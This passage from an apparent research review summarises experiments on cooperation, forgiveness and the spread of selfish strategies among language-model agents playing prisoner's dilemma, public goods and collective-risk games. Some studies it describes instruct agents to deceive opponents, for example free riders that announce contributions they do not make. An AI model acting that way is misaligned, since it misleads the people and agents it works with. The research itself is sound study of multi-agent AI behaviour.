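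The longer games are weaker evidence. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so the one copy GPT-4o mini gained at 10 per cent could be luck. At 25 per cent no strategy gained or lost a copy, which they call a sweet spot for stability. But their method rounds to whole agents, so a strategy with two copies had to score about 12 per cent above average to gain one or 13 per cent below to lose one. Smaller differences in score would not have changed the number of copies.

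*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that language models in earlier research mostly played like always-cooperate or tit-for-tat and barely responded to the probability that the game would continue. GPT-4o mini's behaviour fits this pattern, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is a clear exception.

### What the prompt contributes

The measured p and q depend on a model's instructions as well as on the model itself. Akata and colleagues changed GPT-4's behaviour with one sentence about mistakes, and *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) notes that prompt wording heavily influences how a model plays. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play in English and Vietnamese, then trained a classifier to recognise which classic strategy the play in each game resembled. Switching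 the language sometimes made as much difference as switching the model.

In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o recognised a repeated prisoner's dilemma from an unlabelled description. The researchers had changed the payoffs, but GPT-4o used some of the textbook ones in its reasoning. A model that plays tit-for-tat because it recognises the textbook problem may behave differently on a rate-limited service, where nothing in its task resembles a game.

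### Strategies written in advance

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies rather than choose one move at a time. GPT-4o then turned the strategies into code. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. Twelve agents, each with one of these attitudes, then competed in a Moran process, drawing a strategy at random for every match of 1,000 rounds. The process ended when all twelve agents had the same attitude.

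Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran each condition 500 times instead of 100. There were three kinds of prompt. One used the language of game theory, one described a realistic situation such as a trade negotiation, and one had the model criticise and rewrite its own strategy. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over, averaged across the twelve combinations of model and prompt, with the range in brackets.

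| Starting population | Aggressive share at the start | Takeovers without errors | Takeovers with 10% action errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 33% | 13% (2–27%) | 29% (14–40%) |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 67% | 42% (12–65%) | 65% (52–77%) |

If all three attitudes did equally well, each would take over at a rate about equal to its starting share of the population. When nobody made errors, aggressive agents took over less often than that in all twelve combinations, even when they started with a majority. In the balanced population without errors, cooperative agents took over most often in ten combinations, and neutral agents narrowly did in the other two.

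With errors, aggressive agents that started with a 67 per cent majority took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs. Only three combinations exceeded that starting share, at 70, 73 and 77 per cent, and the 70 per cent result is within sampling error of it. Errors mostly removed the disadvantage of being aggressive, without giving aggressive agents a general advantage.

Willis and colleagues suggest that errors make aggression harder to recognize. Without errors, a defection after a long run of cooperation must be deliberate, but with them it might be a slip, so cooperative agents have less reason to retaliate. Their payoffs suggest that cooperative agents lost most of their advantage mainly because they failed to recover from their own mistakes. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote strategies from the game-theory prompt, errors hardly changed what aggressive agents earned from cooperative ones (1.42 points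 per round without errors, 1.45 with). But what cooperative agents earned from each other fell from 2.99 to 2.07, below the 2.25 that two strict tit-for-tat players would average at the same error rate. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies recovered better and still earned 2.62 from each other.

The attitude in the prompt is also a poor guide to what a strategy does. "Aggressive" strategies were often far from always-defect, and their takeovers did not always lead to very low payoffs. With the game-theory prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 1.00 per round from each other, which is full mutual defection, and took over from a majority in only 12 per cent of error-free runs. After the model had criticised and rewritten them, they took over in 59 per cent of runs, partly because they had become more cooperative. They then earned 2.43 per round from each other, much closer to the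 3 points of full cooperation.

Willis and colleagues point out that writing strategies as code lets a user inspect and test them before deployment. But the strategies are then fixed, so the experiment doesn't test how agents would change their behaviour during a game or after seeing what others earn. An attitude that dies out can't return, and with only twelve agents, chance strongly affects the results. Comparisons between companies need extra care because Zúñiga Bolívar had each company's model turn its own strategies into code. A model that writes worse code could look less cooperative or more aggressive than the strategies it planned.

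### Reading each other's code

Agents that publish their code could in principle learn each other's p and q before playing. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can understand strategies from their code. The models read 239 programs and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, even after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names. The models did worse on programs that made random choices, and any strategy that forgives with probability q makes such choices. The test also doesn't show whether models can recognise forgiveness, because always-cooperate and strict tit-for-tat would both cooperate with this partner in every round.

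In the main experiment, agents running on Kimi-K2 wrote programs that could read their opponent's code, and revised them over ten rounds of competition. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to use deception where it helped, and some only to maximise their payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, their programs became simpler over time as they stopped relying on the opponent's code and settled on variants of tit-for-tat that responded to past moves.

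Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate which type would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on how common each type was at the start. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins at each other's expense, the pure payoff-maximisers took over from every starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the prisoner's dilemma favours cooperation because tit-for-tat is simple to program, and note that models have seen it often in training. The Coin Game has no such simple, familiar strategy, which makes it closer to most real tasks.

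### Longer recall

In theory, longer memory lets an agent respond more mildly to a single defection. But Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found that language models often cooperate less when they can recall more rounds. They had seven open-weight models play four games against copies of themselves, for up to 500 rounds with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each one. They varied how many past rounds the models could see, and cooperation fell as recall grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

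The two-player prisoner's dilemma was mostly an exception. Five models cooperated essentially all the time whether they saw two past rounds or eighty. Cooperation fell from 97 to 85 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 92 to 21 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. The stability of the other five may explain why Tewolde and colleagues found that memory made little difference in the same game.

When two copies of a model always cooperate, we can't tell how forgiving the model is, because neither copy ever defects. The five steady models could be playing anything from strict tit-for-tat to always-cooperate. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) avoids this problem by also having GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other models play against partners with fixed strategies, including one that always defects and one that plays at random.

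Liu and colleagues attributed the decline in cooperation to the content of the models' record rather than its length. In a two-player trust game, they showed models eighty rounds of history but replaced all except the latest two with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially. A defection that stays in view for eighty rounds seems to keep provoking retaliation long after a player that responds only to the previous round would have stopped. When one player saw two rounds and the other eighty, the player with the longer record cooperated less.

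Asking models to reason in writing before each move usually made the decline worse, but the kind of reasoning also mattered. The researchers retrained Mistral-7B on examples from a different game that considered the long-term benefits of cooperation. Its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma then rose from 85 to 100 per cent when it could see eighty rounds. They did not test the retrained model against a defector, so the training may have made it reciprocate more steadily or simply cooperate whatever its partner does.

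## What happens when selfish agents join groups of language-model agents

The experiment closest to the theory is in the 2026 paper that describes the rate-limited service. Willis and colleagues mixed cooperative and selfish strategies in groups of 4 to 256 agents, then simulated 512 users who copied one another's set-ups. Language models wrote the strategies in advance, as in the pairwise tournaments with twelve agents.

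Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described a strategy in words and then turned it into code. The prompt asked for either a collective or a selfish attitude, using four synonyms for each, such as "prosocial" and "opportunistic". Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three 20-round games:

- **Public goods:** the n-player prisoner's dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1 at every group size, so b/c is fixed.
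- **Collective risk:** everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and nothing otherwise. Contributing costs 1 either way.
- **Common pool:** agents harvest a stock that regrows. Cooperators take half as much as defectors, and if everybody defects while the stock is full, it never recovers.

### How many others have to cooperate

Willis and colleagues tested how each strategy reacts by running it in a four-player, seven-round game against all 5,461 possible histories of its opponents' cooperation. They compared the results with simple reference rules. One family of these rules, which they label CC, cooperates in the first round and then whenever at least a given number of opponents cooperated in the previous round.

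In the public goods game, Gemini's collective strategies were on average closest to CC(3), which requires all three opponents to cooperate. Claude's and GPT's were closer to CC(1), which requires only one. In a group of four, CC(3) is strict tit-for-tat under the unanimity rule, and CC(1) is the softest of Joshi's threshold rules.

CC(3) protects a group from defectors much better than CC(1) does. Excluding the fixed endowment, a lone defector among three CC(3) players earns 1.5 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while players in a fully cooperative group each earn 20 over the game. Among three CC(1) players, the defector earns 1.5 in every round, for a total of 30. At these payoffs, always-defect earns more than CC(1) whoever else is in the group, so it would take over from any starting share.

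The labels describe averages, however, and the strategies behind each average varied widely. Willis and colleagues also published the code that lay nearest to each average in the public goods game. The collective examples work as follows:

| Model | Cooperates if, in the last round | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | at least half of the others cooperated | cooperates with probability 0.25 to 0.7, depending on how many did |
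| Gemini | the number of others who cooperated was at least half the group size | defects once, then tries cooperating again with probability 0.5 per round |
| GPT | at least half of the group cooperated, itself included | defects until cooperation recovers |

None of these is the unanimity rule, not even Gemini's. In a group of four, Gemini's example keeps cooperating if two of the three others do. It still cooperates in about a third of rounds when the group never reaches the example's threshold.

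All three thresholds grow with the group. In a group of 64, each example keeps cooperating alongside about 31 or 32 defectors. A contributor breaks even in this game when half the group contributes, earning exactly what it would if everyone defected. A group-minded agent could therefore reasonably give up at that point, but this leaves a free rider unpunished as long as half the group contributes.

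### Welfare as the selfish share rises

Willis and colleagues next mixed each model's collective and selfish strategies in every proportion, sampling 200 groups for each mix. They scored total payoffs from 0 per cent for the worst possible outcome to 100 per cent for the best. In the public goods game, this score equals the share of cooperative moves.

With Claude and GPT, welfare in the public goods game collapsed when only about 40 per cent of the group had collective strategies. Willis and colleagues infer that these strategies generally keep cooperating as long as a significant minority of the others do, which fits the published code fairly well. GPT did worst in mostly selfish groups, where almost no agents cooperated in any round.

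Gemini's groups did well even when every member was selfish. Its selfish strategies cooperated much more readily than those of the other models, especially in the first round, and this gave other group members cooperation to reciprocate. The strictness of Gemini's collective strategies can't explain the result, because these groups contained none.

Agents called "selfish" here can still cooperate. The published example of a selfish Claude strategy defects in the first two rounds and the last. In between, it cooperates with a probability that rises with the number of other agents that cooperated, up to one half in a group of four. In the theory's terms, many of these agents are very unreliable reciprocators.

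In the collective-risk game, welfare peaked when about half the group was collective, because contributions beyond the target are wasted. Claude's groups needed about 40 per cent collective strategies to do well, GPT's 45 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. In mostly selfish groups, results got worse faster as group size increased. In the common-pool game, Gemini did well in groups of four at any mix, but in groups of 64 it reached only half the possible welfare even when all strategies were collective.

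These tests measure a group's total earnings, not how those earnings are divided among its members. A group can do well with many selfish members while those members earn more than everyone else. In that case, selfish agents would become more common if users could switch agents.

### When users copy each other

To study switching, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, the users' agents played at least four games in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared payoffs with one other user and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude, following the rule in the first section with β = 1. A user who copied received a random new strategy from the set matching that model and attitude. Each user's model also had a 0.25 per cent chance of changing at random, as did their attitude.

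The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs.

| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish users dominated all three games. The score of 23 per cent in the collective-risk game is no better than the roughly 24 per cent that a group of 64 scores when everybody defects, so it does not indicate partial success. The worst possible outcome is to miss the target by one contribution, because all the other contributions are wasted. In the public goods game, 65 per cent of users ended up with selfish GPT agents, the type that had done worst in groups of its own type.

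The 11 per cent of collective users who remained in that game may have persisted only because random changes keep reintroducing the losing attitude. At this mutation rate, those changes would keep the collective share at about 11 per cent if collective agents earned less than the others by 4 per cent of the possible payoff range. An agent loses that much by cooperating two or three more times than the others in a 20-round game.

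Stronger selection made the public goods results worse:

| Strength of selection β | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53% | 71% | 23% | 19% |
| 1 | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| 4 | 18% | 49% | 4% | 1% |

Payoffs in this simulation range from 0 to 1, so with β = 1 even the largest possible payoff gap leads to copying only 73 per cent of the time. Real users who respond more strongly to results would be nearer the bottom row.

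Welfare did not always fall when fewer users chose collective agents. In the common-pool game with groups of four and β = 4, only 12 per cent of users had collective agents, yet welfare reached 94 per cent. Most users had switched to selfish Gemini agents, which manage the stock well in small groups.

### Comparison with the theory

Sadhukhan and colleagues predict that larger groups tolerate less imperfection when b/c is fixed. The next table applies the unanimity rule to the 20-round public goods game used here, assuming that no agent exploits knowing which round is last.

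| What a population of reciprocators can tolerate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgiveness q, if p = 1 and defectors are rare | 65% | 48% |
| Non-reciprocity 1 − p, if q = 0 and defectors are rare | 55% | 6% |
| Share of defectors, if p = 1 and q = 0 | 70% | 5% |
| Share of defectors, if p = 1 and q = 0.2 | 46% | 2% |

The simulations show an effect in the same direction, and the large fall in the tolerated share of defectors may explain why groups of 4 and 64 differed so much. But this match might be a coincidence, because the models' strategies mostly did not follow the unanimity rule.

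A threshold of half the group accounts for the results more directly. Suppose some agents always defect and the rest cooperate whenever the number of others who cooperated is at least half the group size. In groups of four, a population that starts with mostly cooperators settles at about 28 per cent defectors, and about 60 per cent of all moves are cooperative, close to the simulation's 65 per cent. In groups of 64, defectors earn more at every mix of the two types. A single agent's choice determines whether cooperation continues only if exactly 32 of the 63 others are cooperators, and even then the agent gains less by sustaining cooperation over the whole game than it would have earned by defecting in the first round.

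Willis and colleagues instead attribute the better results in small groups to selection between groups. A group of four sometimes consists entirely of collective agents, and if it earns much more than other groups, the collective attitude can spread even though selfish agents do better within mixed groups. They had each agent play only a few games per generation so that lucky groupings would affect payoffs. Raising the number of games from 4 to 16 averages out much of that luck, but the share of collective users in groups of four stayed at 40 per cent, so luck probably matters little. A collective agent is more likely to have cooperative partners in a small group, which raises its average payoff however many games it plays.

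Several other features prevent a direct test of the limits:

- All agents knew that the game had 20 rounds. The selfish strategies almost always defected in the last one, as did many of Gemini's collective strategies, whereas the theory assumes that nobody knows when the game will end.
- The residents did not share one p and q. Each attitude covered hundreds of different rules, many of which also depended on the agent's own moves or on the round number.
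- The selfish agents sometimes reciprocated, and nothing in the results says how the collective strategies would fare against a rare agent that always defects.
- The public goods game kept b/c fixed, so it can't test the prediction that larger groups tolerate more when the total benefit grows with the group.

The collective-risk game is closer to that last case, since each member receives 2 whatever the group's size, yet larger groups still did worse. But in that game an agent's contribution matters only if it decides whether the group reaches the target, which happens less often in larger groups, whereas every contribution helps in Sadhukhan and colleagues' model.

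In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Zúñiga Bolívar notes that cooperative strategies kept their advantage in pairwise games among twelve agents but lost it in Willis and colleagues' simulations. These results appear to conflict, and the paper leaves open whether the selection process or population size is responsible. According to the theory, larger populations tolerate more imperfection, so population size is an unlikely cause and group size is a more likely one.

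### Adding agents that always cooperate

If too many selfish agents destroy cooperation, a few unconditional cooperators might restore it. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in public goods games with ten players and ten rounds. Zero, one or two of the players were programs that contributed everything they had in every round. The rest ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 and could contribute any share of their wealth. Each contribution was tripled and split equally among all ten players, so a player got back 30 per cent of what it put in.

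Across 108 games, groups without a steady contributor typically started by contributing about 55 per cent, which fell by about 3 percentage points per round. One steady contributor almost stopped the decline. With two, the other players' contributions rose by about 1 percentage point per round. Letting players see what each member contributed, instead of only the average, helped about as much as adding one steady contributor.

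Under the unanimity rule, a steady contributor would make no difference once anyone else had defected, so the players must have been reacting to the general level of contributions, more as they would under the proportional rule. But they did not match that level fully. If they had contributed exactly the average share that the others gave in the previous round, one steady contributor would have raised their contributions from 55 to about 84 per cent by round ten, and two would have raised them to about 95 per cent.

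Hu and colleagues also asked the players to predict the others' average contribution. Relative to their own predictions, players gave about 4 points less in groups with two steady contributors than in groups with none. The paper calls this strategic free-riding, but some of the gap arises because the steady contributors raise the average being predicted. If ordinary players all contribute 55 per cent and two programs contribute everything, the average of the others is 65 per cent, so a player that simply matches its ordinary partners falls 10 points short of an accurate prediction.

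After the ten rounds, each player entered a single round with nine strangers. Players that had met steady contributors gave no significantly different amount from those that hadn't, except for GPT-4.1 players that had met two of them in a game with public contributions. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models had adapted to their surroundings without adopting a norm of cooperation. Reciprocity also predicts this result, since a player has nothing to reciprocate in a single round with strangers.

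Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, found that cooperative companions can also reduce cooperation. They set up societies of five copies of a small open-weight model, in which every pair played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In some societies, they told two of the five agents to be "resilient cooperators", who treat an occasional defection as a mistake and punish it only briefly. Agents could not tell which partners they had met before.

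With the resilient cooperators present, the other agents cooperated 9 percentage points more often in three models trained to reason at length before answering, but 10 points less often in two ordinary instruction-following models. Jung and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of model, but a separate test suggests another explanation. In that test, they measured how much less often each model cooperated after a partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated. This drop is close to p − q, but it covers only rounds after the model itself had cooperated.

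| Model | Drop in cooperation after exploitation | Effect of resilient cooperators on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93 points | +14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47 points | +12 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14 points | −9 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 9 points | +1 point |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −28 points | −12 points |

The larger p − q is, the more a reactive agent should respond to cooperative partners. Four of the five models, all but Gemma, fit this pattern. Llama cooperated more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, so it cooperated less when its partners were more cooperative. Olmo barely changed, although it belongs to the reasoning group.

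In every model, the resilient cooperators also cooperated less in mixed societies than when all five agents had the same instructions, by 4 points for Qwen and 24 for Gemma.

Neither study let strategies spread according to payoffs. An agent that always contributes earns less than anyone in the same group who contributes less, so users who copy the most successful strategies would abandon it. Until they did, its unconditional cooperation would make it easier for always-defect to invade the population. Steady cooperators might still be useful if an operator pays to keep them running.

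### Agents that hardly adapt

The theory's limits depend on agents changing their behaviour in response to others. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh and colleagues tested whether five commercial models do this in a collective-risk game. Six players started with 40 units each and contributed 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. The group's target was 120 units, or a fair share of 20 per player. If the group fell short, its members lost everything they had left with probability p (here the risk of loss, not reciprocity). Contributing nothing is best for the group when the risk is below one half, and reaching the target exactly is best when the risk is higher.

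Four of the models contributed about 20 units at every level of risk from 10 to 100 per cent. Grok 4.20 contributed far more, and usually kept contributing long after the target was safe. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when there was no risk, although doing so could not benefit anybody. When asked separately, three of the models mostly identified which choice earned more, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions did not.

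The models reacted to their partners, though not always usefully. When a model was grouped with five programs that never contributed, the group could not reach the target. Qwen3-235B still gave about 30 units and kept contributing after failure was certain, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave about 8 and then stopped.

A group that plans to reach its target exactly can fail because of one unreliable member, as a group under the unanimity rule can. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents reached the target in all 60 of their games at three levels of risk. When a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last, when the group still needed a fair share from every member to reach the target. Groups of Claude or Grok agents could make up the shortfall because they tended to contribute more than the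 target required.

Generous partners had a different effect here than in Hu and colleagues' experiment. As the number of Grok agents in a group rose from one to five, most other models contributed less, and GPT-5.6 Luna's contribution fell to about half of its fair share. Much of this contrast comes from differences in the games' rules. In a public goods game, every extra contribution adds to the pot, but in a game with a group target, contributions beyond the target are wasted.

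Huynh and colleagues' selection results, in which the fair-share model could win in larger populations, look more hopeful than those of Willis and colleagues, but the two sets of results don't conflict. Huynh and colleagues raised the population from 6 to 30 and kept groups at six, while Willis and colleagues raised the group size from 4 to 64 and kept the population at 512. The theory predicts that enlarging the population helps cooperators and enlarging the groups hurts them.

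Reciprocity may have had little to do with the fair-share model's success, because the model hardly changed its contributions. In this game, an agent that gives too little can cause its own group to miss the target and then risks losing its savings along with everyone else. That protection disappears if the whole population is a single group, because everyone then shares the same outcome. At 90 per cent risk, groups in such a population reached the target 47 per cent of the time under selection, compared with 76 per cent with randomly chosen models.

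### Evolving the agents' written rules

Users and developers can also rewrite an agent's instructions instead of choosing among fixed types. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, rewrite the instructions for two opposing teams. The teams, three cooperators and three free riders, played a 20-round public goods game. Besides contributing, players could send messages or pay to reduce another player's wealth.

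Each team followed a ranked list of written rules. The cooperators' initial rules were to contribute at least 60 per cent of their wealth and to punish anyone who gave less than 10 per cent for two rounds. The free riders' rules were to give at most 15 per cent, to announce high contributions without making them, and to occasionally contribute just enough to avoid punishment. Over 30 generations, the language model revised each team's rules in turn and kept versions that scored well against the other team.

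The cooperators' score rose from 0.37 to 0.78, and the free riders' score rose from 0.18 to 0.78. The scores also ended at about the same level when the researchers changed the multiplier on contributions from 1.5 to 1.2, 2 or 3. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the free riders had to contribute to avoid punishment, and the cooperators had to punish to keep contributions high.

Selection here used a score rather than payoffs, so this result is not directly comparable with Willis and colleagues' finding, though it looks like the opposite. Half of the score's weight is on how fully the agents use the common pool. The score also deducts points for free-riding within a team and adds a fixed 0.3 for survival, although no agent can die in this game. Its maximum is therefore 0.8. Selection rewarded the supposed free riders for using the pool fully, whereas the users in Willis and colleagues' study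 copied whoever earned more.

When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the free riders only for lowering the cooperators' score, that score stayed near 0.2 in all 21 generations that produced valid results. Punishment did not protect the cooperators from opponents with nothing to gain from the pool. The free riders' own score was about 0.8 in this run, even though their starting rules forbade contributing, so it is unclear how the scores relate to contributions. Each result also comes from a single run that tested every set of rules in only two games.

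Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which the agents' behaviour collapsed into defection when prompts spread according to individual success, but the prompts remained prosocial when selection acted on whole groups.
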